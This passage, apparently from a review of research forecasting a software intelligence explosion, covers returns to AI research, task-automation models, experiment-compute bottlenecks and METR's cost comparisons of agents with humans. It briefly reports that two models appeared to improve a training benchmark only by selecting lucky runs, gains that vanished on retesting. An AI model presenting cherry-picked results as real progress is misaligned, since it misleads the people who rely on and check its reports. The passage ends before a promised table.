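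Other studies fit a statistical model in which capability depends on compute and date. This approach uses more of the data but requires stronger assumptions. The threefold estimate from 2024, for example, assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. According to Ho, who led that study, Whitfill has argued that this assumption could inflate the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. The estimate of r would then be too high by the same factor.

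Individual comparisons still suggest that progress is fast. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Ho uses this and similar comparisons to calculate a two- to fivefold gain per year.

Some apparent gains come from incomplete accounting. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. A study that leaves out BERT's training compute records a gain of more than thirtyfold. Companies can also tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at other work, which exaggerates progress.

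#### How fast research effort is growing

The assumption that effort triples every year is also uncertain. Research uses several inputs, which grow at different rates, so Cunningham and colleagues weight each growth rate by the input's share of spending. They reason that a company minimising its costs would spend on each input until an extra dollar brought the same benefit whichever input it went to. An input's share of spending then equals the elasticity of research effort to that input.

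They cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If staff grew 2.5-fold and compute accounts for the remaining two-thirds of the cost, then

g_R = (1/3 × ln 2.5) + (2/3 × ln 3.3) ≈ 1.10

which is a tripling each year. Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling for both effort and efficiency, so their r is 1.0.

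If effort grew fivefold instead, r would be 0.7 with threefold progress and 1.4 with tenfold progress. If effort only doubled, r would be 1.6 and 3.3 respectively. The tripling of effort also leaves out the rapid growth in automated research during 2026, so effort is now growing faster than that.

The two growth rates should come from the same years. A tenfold rate that reflects recent advances in post-training shouldn't be combined with growth in effort from an earlier period. Ho is unsure how fast progress was before those advances, so the tenfold rate may not describe the steady growth that the ratio method requires.

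### Objections to the estimates

Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in the estimates of r, including their own. Some of their objections suggest that the estimates are too low, and others that they are too high.

#### Research from outside the field

A count of papers on language models misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, uses shortcuts between layers (residual connections) that were inspired largely by computer vision. Measuring only the staff and compute of AI companies similarly misses the academic research those companies use.

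Including this outside work would probably raise r. Staff and compute have likely grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so a broader measure of effort would grow more slowly, while the growth of algorithmic efficiency would be unchanged. The size of the correction is hard to judge, because adding every computer vision paper would include much irrelevant work, and academic ideas may contribute less if they fail at the scale of the largest models.

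#### Headcount and spending on data

Headcount is a crude measure of research effort because it includes people who do no research. If the number of non-research staff has grown faster than the number of researchers, or if recent recruits are less productive than earlier ones, headcount overstates the growth of effort and makes r look too low. If better tools have made each researcher more productive, headcount understates that growth and makes r look too high.

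Total research spending has to be adjusted for prices to be a good measure, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't. Cunningham and colleagues know of no existing price index that suits this mix of compute and labor.

The estimates also leave out spending on data. Ho thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. If that spending has grown faster than staff and compute, research effort has grown faster than the estimates assume, and r is lower. Some of the measured gains may also come from using existing methods in larger training runs, in which case the estimates overstate the contribution of research.

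#### Compute for experiments

The estimate of 1.89 for language models relies on a count of papers and does not measure compute separately. Ho and Whitfill therefore also used data on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.85 a year and compute spending at 1.3. Based on OpenAI's 2024 budget, they gave compute about two-thirds of the weight, so total effort grew at about 1.15. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew at 1.1, or threefold a year, which makes r about 0.96, half the estimate from paper counts.

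The effective value is lower still if companies automate research but cannot add compute for experiments. With the same two-thirds weight on compute, doubling the number of automated researchers multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. The effective r is then a third of the original estimate, so 1.89 falls to 0.63 and 0.96 falls to 0.32. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the OpenAI-based estimate would rise to 2.0, but a third of that is still below one. By this formula, efficiency would have to improve more than thirtyfold a year for progress to accelerate.

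Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Automated researchers could also design experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. They might often learn enough from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Forethought still lowers its range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when hardware is fixed.

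The disagreement is about how much algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a useful experiment. The full r would apply if that compute fell in proportion to the gain in efficiency, but only a third of r would apply if it didn't fall at all.

#### Extrapolation beyond past experience

Jones developed his formula for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of automated researchers could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The formula sets no limit on how much research can usefully happen at once, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

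The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an alternative model in which the current level of technology limits the benefit of adding more researchers. This model avoids implying instant progress but is harder to estimate from data. The implication of instant progress mainly affects predictions about sudden surges in research, whereas r describes the trend over many doublings.

Forethought defends the general form of the relationship with evidence from transistors and solar panels. Their costs fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, over decades and several orders of magnitude. This support is indirect, because production differs from research and spending on research into both technologies was also growing. AI research effort has also grown much faster than research in the wider economy, so AI's own record is a better guide to rapid growth than the data Jones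 had.

The historical r could still overstate future returns if compute stops growing. Forethought notes that growing compute has repeatedly let researchers look for easy improvements at a new scale. With fixed compute, they would have to keep searching at the same scale, and good ideas might run out faster.

### Experiments that could improve the estimates

Ho and Whitfill think that statistical work on existing records has already yielded most of what it can, and that experiments would now teach researchers more. They suggest three:

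- Give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. This would show how far a shortage of compute slows discovery.
- Test whether algorithms that work well in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can rely more on cheap experiments.
- Train models under controlled conditions to separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms.

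Random assignment of compute matters because companies tend to give more of it to projects that already look promising. A simple comparison of teams with more and less compute would therefore mix the effect of the compute with the effect of the idea's quality.

Such experiments would be expensive, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

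Suppose managers expected 15% more progress from doubling the researchers, 30% from doubling the compute and 50% from doubling both. The last answer implies a λ of about 0.58, because 2^0.58 is 1.5. The separate gains multiply to 1.15 × 1.30, also about 1.5, so the two inputs would work largely independently. If doubling both brought much more than 50%, each input would depend heavily on the other, and adding researchers alone would achieve little. These answers would only be opinions, though, and managers might be wrong about conditions they had never worked under.

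Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the question. Testing a method at the scale of the largest models takes as much compute as training one of them, which few organisations can afford. The experiments they propose also wouldn't directly measure idea difficulty (β). Estimating it requires consistent records of effort and progress over several years, and AI companies have not published the training compute, research staffing and spending figures needed for them.

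## How better models become more research

Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research and on how much research effort a better model supplies. A new model may do kinds of research that the previous one could not. It may also do the old kinds with less inference compute (K), so the same chips support more research. These gains affect the loop differently, and neither can fully replace the other.

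### Counting automated researchers

The simplest models treat automated researchers as identical workers and assume a company has as many as its inference compute can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ now. If efficiency kept improving at its current pace, the automated workforce would then grow 100-fold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

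This way of counting makes quality and quantity interchangeable. If an automated researcher does a tenth of an expert's work, ten of them replace the expert. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, objects to this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). Tadepalli notes that Jones's law implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is implausible, so is the idea that enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one.

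Davidson and Houlden convert quality into extra copies one small step at a time, so they don't have to assume that hundreds of ordinary researchers could match a genius. Suppose a slightly better model speeds up research 1.5-fold, and tripling the number of copies would do the same. Six such steps speed up research about 11-fold, and the final model counts as 729 copies of the first. This method assumes that each step up in quality helps as much as the last, and nobody has data on that for researchers better than the best humans.

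### Tadepalli's task model

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only humans can do the rest. On the tasks AI can do, its efficiency ν is the amount of work it does per unit of inference compute, measured in units of one human researcher's work. With K units of inference compute, total AI labour is X = νK. The number of human researchers (L) and the stock of chips stay fixed.

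The tasks complement one another, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. At σ = 0, research moves at the pace of its most neglected task. Between 0 and 1, extra work on other tasks helps, but by less and less. Tadepalli uses 0.61. A year earlier, Benjamin Jones, who is not the economist Jones's law is named after, had built a model with similar components. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) argues that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of bottlenecks.

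If a company divides its people and compute among the tasks as well as possible, total research effort is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The first term is the automated work and the second is the human work. The formula holds while α is below X/(L + X). Above that point, AI labour is spread so thinly that people go back to helping with automated tasks, and total effort is L + X.

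#### The ceiling on research effort

Suppose AI labour becomes unlimited. With σ = 0.61, the exponent on X is (0.61 − 1)/0.61, or −0.64. Because it is negative, the first term shrinks to nothing as X grows, and the formula reduces to

ceiling on R = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The exponent is now −1/0.39, or −2.56, so halving the human-only share raises the ceiling by a factor of 2^2.56, or about 5.9. Part of this gain comes from concentrating the same people on half as many tasks, which doubles the staff on each. At σ = 0, the whole gain comes from that doubling. Otherwise, the rest comes from the abundant automated work, which makes up for some of the remaining shortage. The result is sensitive to σ. At 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, halving the human-only share would raise the ceiling 59-fold.

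The table applies the formula to a company with 1,000 human researchers. Each figure gives the total research effort as a number of researchers.

| Share of tasks automated | AI labour of 10,000 | AI labour of 100,000 | AI labour of 1 million | Unlimited AI labour (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 | 5,800 | 5,900 |
| 75% | 9,000 | 22,700 | 31,300 | 35,000 |
| 90% | 11,000 | 68,200 | 207,000 | 367,000 |

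With half of the tasks automated, a hundred times more AI labour raises research effort by only about a third, because the remaining human tasks limit the total. With 10,000 units of AI labour, automating more tasks also soon stops helping, because total effort can't exceed that of the 11,000 workers available. Large gains require both more AI labour and a larger share of automated tasks.

### Two conditions for an explosion

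To close the loop, Tadepalli lets both quantities improve with the level of AI technology, A. A 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share by μ%. Research effort feeds into A through Jones's law, with the same duplication parameter λ and idea difficulty β as before. Progress keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

- **Efficiency:** λη/β > 1
- **Capability:** λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

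The left-hand sides are the efficiency returns and the capability returns. Efficiency returns are how many times AI labour doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the same measure for the ceiling. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress speeds up.

Suppose λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and η = 1, so the efficiency returns are 1.2. If μ is 0.2, each doubling of A cuts the human-only share by just 13%, which raises the ceiling 1.43-fold. Research effort eventually grows no faster than the ceiling. It then multiplies the growth rate by 1.43^0.6, or 1.24, while harder ideas divide it by 2^0.5, or 1.41. Growth therefore slows by about 12% with each doubling, however cheap AI labour becomes. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which activities with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of total costs.

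The opposite failure occurs when capability improves quickly and efficiency does not. The same compute must then cover more tasks. If η is only 0.5, each doubling of A raises the supply of AI labour 1.41-fold, and growth eventually slows by about 13% per doubling even if the human-only share shrinks very fast. Without any efficiency gains, the number of automated researchers would stay constant, and a constant workforce can't sustain exponential growth when ideas get harder to find.

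With η = 1 and μ = 0.4, both returns are about 1.2 and growth accelerates. In this model some tasks always remain for humans, but growth can still explode if the human-only share keeps shrinking fast enough.

Tadepalli's answer to the quality objection is incomplete because it treats any quality improvement on a task AI can already do as an efficiency gain. On this view, a system that writes excellent code is equivalent to a larger number of systems that write adequate code. This is easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole, but it is still hard to accept for choosing a research direction, where many mediocre suggestions may be worth less than one good one.

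### Estimating inference efficiency

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns with the growth-ratio method. The denominator is the growth in staff at leading AI companies, which has been about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022 (a logarithmic rate of 0.86).

The numerator should measure the compute needed to run a model, but most studies of algorithmic progress measure the compute needed to train one. The closest estimate comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who tracked the price of using openly available models to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found this price fell 3.2-fold a year. The estimate relies on few models and a short period, from April 2024 to November 2025, so Tadepalli averages it with three estimates based on training compute.

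| Evidence | Yearly gain | Logarithmic rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Compute to pretrain language models | 2.7× | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Language-model improvements that work at any scale | 1.1× | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Compute to train image classifiers | 2.5× | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 2.5× | 0.92 | – |

The efficiency returns are therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the supply of AI labour by about 2.1, only slightly more than the doubling needed to maintain the pace of progress.

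The weights matter a great deal when the result is this close to one. Using only the price estimate would give returns of 1.36. Dropping the third row and sharing its weight between the other two training estimates would give 1.24. Counting experiment compute as part of research effort, however, raises the denominator to 1.15 and lowers the returns to 0.80.

Epoch AI found much larger declines in AI prices, with the price of a fixed level of performance falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Those declines partly reflect cheaper chips and changes in companies' pricing. They also reflect extra training, since using ten to a hundred times more compute to train a model can reduce the compute needed to run it about tenfold. A company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep reducing its running costs this way.

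### From time horizons to a share of tasks

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task that takes a human expert less time than the model's time horizon, and none that take longer. Each task is weighted by its length, so a ten-hour task counts as much as ten one-hour tasks. The automated share is the fraction of all working hours that belong to tasks within the horizon.

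Finally, Tadepalli assumes that the lengths of the long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working hours in tasks longer than a given length falls by the same factor each time that length doubles. With a tail index of 1.31, that factor is 2^1.31, or about 2.5, so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

According to METR, horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a logarithmic rate of 1.93 a year. Some of this growth came from larger training runs, which a software explosion couldn't rely on, so Tadepalli counts only the 46% that another study attributes to better algorithms. The human-only share then shrinks at a rate of

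1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93 ≈ 1.16 a year

Dividing by the product of (1 − σ) and the growth of research effort (0.39 × 0.86) gives capability returns of 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the ceiling on research about 11-fold.

### The simulation and its 49%

To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from ranges that cover the published estimates, and repeated this 200,000 times.

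| | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The capability condition alone held in 37% of draws, the efficiency condition alone in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, so efficiency is the more likely constraint. This finding is more robust than the 49% figure because it depends only on which return is smaller. However, the gap between the two returns is narrower than the baseline figures suggest. The median capability return in the simulation was 2.01 because Tadepalli's ranges for σ and the tail index lie mostly below their baseline values.

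The 49% is the share of draws that meet both conditions, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The ranges for those draws reflect disagreement between studies, many of which cover AI development before AI did much of the research. The figure also assumes the model is right, although the model leaves out experiment compute, full automation and AI systems with better judgement than any human. A result near half is unsurprising because the central estimate for the tighter condition is 1.07, so small errors in either direction change the outcome.

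The simulation is more useful for showing which measurements matter. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

### Does task length measure difficulty?

The capability estimate depends on the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer, but METR's results show many exceptions. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore succeed at one task and fail at another that takes people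 about as long.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, estimates each task's difficulty separately and finds that difficulty varies widely among tasks of the same length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 21 minutes for a task of typical difficulty but 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random. A statistician who works with METR replied with a similar model that gave much longer 80% horizons, partly because it treated tasks without measured human times separately. This dispute affects Tadepalli's method less than it seems to, because the method uses only the horizon's growth rate. The reanalysis found a doubling time of 4.3 months, almost the same as METR's. It also found that steady and accelerating growth fit the data equally well, so the future growth rate is much less certain than the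 past one.

Automation might not increase steadily even if the horizon does. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways and need more help each time. Kwa also notes that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours of work, did not predict whether a model would succeed.

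Anthropic has tried to measure the automated share directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* divides the company's model development into 378 task categories, weighted by staff time. Chan and colleagues report that AI did 1% of this work in March 2026 and 26% by August, with people supervising only at a high level. Tadepalli's fitted curve gives a much higher share, about 88%, for a model with a 16-hour horizon, the longest that METR considers reliable.

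The rates differ too. Anthropic's human-only share fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a logarithmic rate of 0.70 a year, whereas Tadepalli's inputs imply 2.5 a year before removing the effect of growing compute. With Anthropic's rate, the capability returns would be about 0.95, just below the threshold. The comparison is rough because completing work with little supervision is a stricter standard than succeeding half the time, and because growth in the remaining share, from 1% to 26%, may be speeding up. But it suggests that capability could be a tighter constraint than the time-horizon method indicates.

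### The missing long tasks

The Pareto assumption rests on little data. METR has measured human times for 96 of the relevant tasks, and only 15 of these took more than four hours, where Tadepalli's tail begins. The longest took 18.5 hours. People have completed five of the 31 tasks in METR's suite that are estimated to take eight hours or more.

The tail index of the fitted Pareto distribution rises from 0.52 for tasks above one hour to 0.73 above two hours and 1.31 above four. A single Pareto distribution therefore doesn't describe all tasks longer than an hour, since its index would be about the same wherever the fit began. The index is 1.87 for real programming issues from a METR study of open-source developers, but the developers had to choose issues they expected to finish within two hours, which removed long tasks from the sample.

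Lowering the index to 0.52 doesn't overturn the result by itself, because the capability returns only fall to about 1.4, still above one. They are also about 1.4 with the baseline index and σ = 0, but making both changes lowers them to about 0.5. No direct estimate of σ exists for AI and human researchers, so Tadepalli takes its baseline value from Epoch AI's model of economic automation.

Tasks longer than any in the data are a greater worry. The fitted curve places only about 0.6% of research hours in tasks that take more than a working month. That seems low for a field where many projects last months, unless researchers can split most of them into short independent pieces. METR's choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR (2026) added tasks to its suite in January, it found that the new tasks probably reflected a slightly different trend from the old ones.

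### Picking the low apples

In Tadepalli's model, an AI system that can do a task keeps doing it for every new project. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, assume instead that AI systems use up the improvements they are able to find. They compare an algorithm to an apple tree, with an apple for each possible improvement. Robots pick quickly and cheaply but reach only the lower branches. Humans are slower and reach the whole tree. If a share m of the apples is within the robots' reach, the share left on the tree is

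m × e^(−ax − hy) + (1 − m) × e^(−hy)

Here x is the money spent on robots and y is the money spent on humans, and a and h are the rates at which robots and humans find apples. Spending on robots appears only in the first term, so robots cannot reduce the remaining share below 1 − m without human help.

Suppose the robots can reach 40% of the apples and find them five times as fast per dollar as humans. The company then does best to spend on robots until they have picked 25% of all the apples. Humans would have picked 18% for the same money. If the company then spent the same amount again, robots would pick another 9% and humans would pick 13%, so the company gets more apples by splitting the money between robots and humans than by spending it all on robots.

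Each new generation of AI therefore brings a jump in progress, after which humans continue at their old percentage rate from a better starting point. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release models often and human discoveries create new openings for AI. In their model, progress sustains itself only if there are enough apples just above the robots' current reach. If each extra centimetre of reach exposes improvements that add 0.8 centimetres to the next generation's reach, an initial gain of one centimetre leads to a total gain of five centimetres. If each extra centimetre added 1.2 centimetres instead, every gain would be larger than the one before.

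Their evidence from early 2026 is consistent with this. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, set an AI agent to work on a small language model, and it tried about 700 changes in two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut training time by roughly 11%. Karpathy had missed all of them, but most were adjustments to settings. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, two AI contributions saved about 1% each, while Muon, a training method that a human contributor devised, had saved 21%.

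### What agents achieve for their cost

In July, METR (2026) used the same contest to compare AI agents with people at equal cost. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR first estimated the cost of progress made by people. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six changes that gave a combined 9.8% improvement, or around 14 hours for each 1%. After using a language model to estimate the effort behind the other records, METR settled on 16 hours for each 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The cost stayed roughly constant as training time halved from three minutes to one and a half, which would put idea difficulty, β, near zero over that halving. METR doubts that this would last over a wider range.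 The estimate omits much of the background thinking and the outside research that contributors drew on, so the true cost could be considerably higher.

Six models then started from a record set in March 2026, with a training time of about 86 seconds. Each had up to $10,000 for inference and experiments over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested their solutions, because they had picked out lucky runs. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted around 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". People had put work worth about $250,000 into the contest, so the longest horizon is about 1% of the human effort.

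The dollar figures depend heavily on the cost of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 horizon | GPT-5.5 horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The starting record already contained some AI-made improvements, which left fewer easy ones to find. METR also tested agents working alone, and people using agents might achieve much more than people or agents alone. Agents spent 70–90% of their money on experiments because METR gave them constant access to 32 chips. A better set-up would have been cheaper, but METR doubts it would have raised the horizon or the final improvement by much.

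Cunningham's *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern more generally, saying that agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than humans or to be unable to do it at all. The NanoGPT results support this only partly. The newer models had sharply diminishing returns, but each doubling of spending still brought some gain, so METR did not find a firm limit to what they could achieve. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become…* points out that newer models could change this result. If agents remained cheaper than humans at every budget, the two curves would never cross and there would be no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this were true across AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

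On NanoGPT, agents able to find deeper improvements would have helped more than cheaper agents, so capability was the constraint. Tadepalli's calibration suggests that efficiency is the constraint, but at a later stage. In the task model, extra AI labour helps little while humans still do many essential tasks. The amount of AI labour becomes the main constraint only if the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking as quickly as the time-horizon trend implies. A company could therefore be short of capability now and inference compute a few years later.

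## Whether a shortage of experiments stops the loop

An automated researcher can propose a change to a training method and write the code for it in minutes, but testing the change still takes chips and time. If experiment compute doesn't grow, a company could have far more ideas than it can test. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, though he considers one plausible.

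### Why ideas need testing

Machine learning has little theory that predicts which methods will work. A change to a network may look sensible and still make it learn more slowly, so researchers train models with and without the change and compare them. Careful thinking can reduce the number of wasted tests, but a sceptic would reply that it can only do so up to a point. After that, progress would depend on the number of experiments, and each improvement would need more of them than the last because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of chips, progress would slow.

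Automated researchers also use the same chips as experiments and training runs, so a company that runs more automated researchers has less compute left to test their ideas. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

### How companies divide their compute

The best-known figures are for OpenAI in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $5 billion on compute for research and development that year. The estimate is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The accounts spread the research cost over several years. Josh You assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024. The estimate combines training and research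 because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates them.

Final training runs, which produce the released models, accounted for only about $500 million of the $5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run, for GPT-4.5, used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million. The other 90% of the total paid for experiments, the generation of training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The total is uncertain, partly because the documents used projections for the last quarter of the year.

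Denain and Wu (2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*) made similar estimates for two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
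| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models. Excluding those models' training runs lowers the share to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes other video research. The figures also measure spending, not computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

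These figures imply that a company can't gain much experiment compute by reassigning its chips. In 2024, OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on running models for customers. If it had stopped serving them, cancelled every final training run and used all the chips for its other research, compute for that research would have risen by only about half. A software intelligence explosion has to work without buying more chips, though in practice companies keep buying them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

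### Three ways to combine labour and experiments

Economists describe the trade-off between two inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. With experiment compute E and total research labour N, both human and automated, research effort is

R = [γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × N^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ measures the importance of experiments, and 1 − γ is the weight on labour. Here σ describes how well labour replaces experiments, while in Tadepalli's task model, which uses a similar formula, it describes how well work on one task replaces work on another.

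Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combined this formula with Jones's law. They assumed that AI can do everything a human researcher does, that the number of automated researchers grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, and that the stock of chips is fixed. Under these assumptions, whether growth becomes explosive depends on σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effect of ever more labour | Condition for explosive growth |
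|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | Effort eventually grows in proportion to labour | r > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | Effort keeps growing, but more slowly than labour | (1 − γ) × r > 1 |
| σ below 1 | Effort approaches a ceiling | β < 0 |

When σ is above one, careful thought can replace experiments well enough that fixed compute doesn't change the long-run condition for explosive growth. When σ is below one, explosive growth requires ideas to get easier to find as technology improves. If they did, a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

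#### Fixed shares

At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = E^γ × N^(1−γ), which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. Each input then receives a fixed share of spending, whatever happens to prices.

Suppose labour's share is one half and compute is fixed. A 1% increase in automated labour then raises research effort by only 0.5%. Four times the labour doubles effort, and a hundred times the labour raises it tenfold.

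Progress then accelerates only if r exceeds two, so an r of 1.2 is no longer enough. If labour's share were only a third, as OpenAI's budget suggests, r would have to exceed three.

#### Both inputs indispensable

Below σ = 1, research can't do without either input. Suppose σ is 0.5, the two inputs have equal weights, and both start at one. Multiplying labour by ten while the other input stays fixed raises research effort 1.8-fold, and unlimited labour only doubles it.

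Davidson's post gives this ceiling for several values of σ, with equal weights. The table lists those values of σ, converted from the related parameter ρ, and adds the ceilings for a labour weight of one third.

| σ | Ceiling with labour weight of 1/2 | Ceiling with labour weight of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2× | 1.5× |
| 0.67 | 4× | 2.3× |
| 0.83 | 32× | 7.6× |
| 0.87 | 102× | 15× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× | 58× |

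Critics at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of five or six times current research effort. Davidson gives several reasons not to apply such estimates to AI. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise production around a plentiful input.

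Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible, because a company with so much labour could improve every part of its software and choose its experiments far better. Davidson therefore doubts that the maximum speed-up is below ten and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. With equal weights, ten times the labour raises effort 2.8-fold at σ = 0.83 and 3.2-fold at σ = 1, while 100,000 times the labour raises it 20-fold and 316-fold. A shortage of compute could therefore have little effect early in an acceleration and still stop it later.

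This range is a judgement about how much abundant labour could achieve, and it depends on the weights. With a labour weight of one third, a σ of 0.83 gives a ceiling of 7.6, which is below the minimum Davidson finds plausible.

### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected data on OpenAI for 2016–2024, DeepMind for 2014–2024, Anthropic for 2022–2024 and DeepSeek for 2023–2024.

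Their method uses relative prices. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that minimises its costs responds by using more compute per researcher, and the size of its response reveals σ:

ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here L is the number of researchers, w is their wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did no research before 2025, so L counts only humans. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is one, the company uses twice as much compute per researcher, and compute's share of its spending stays the same. If σ is two, it uses four times as much, and the share rises. If σ is one half, it uses only 1.4 times as much, and the share falls.

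#### Two specifications

The first version of the model treats every unit of research compute as equally useful, whatever the size of a company's models. The second assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the company's largest training runs. The input is then the number of such experiments the company can run, E/T, which falls when training compute grows faster than experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated this version by adding training compute to the equation.

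The table shows their estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

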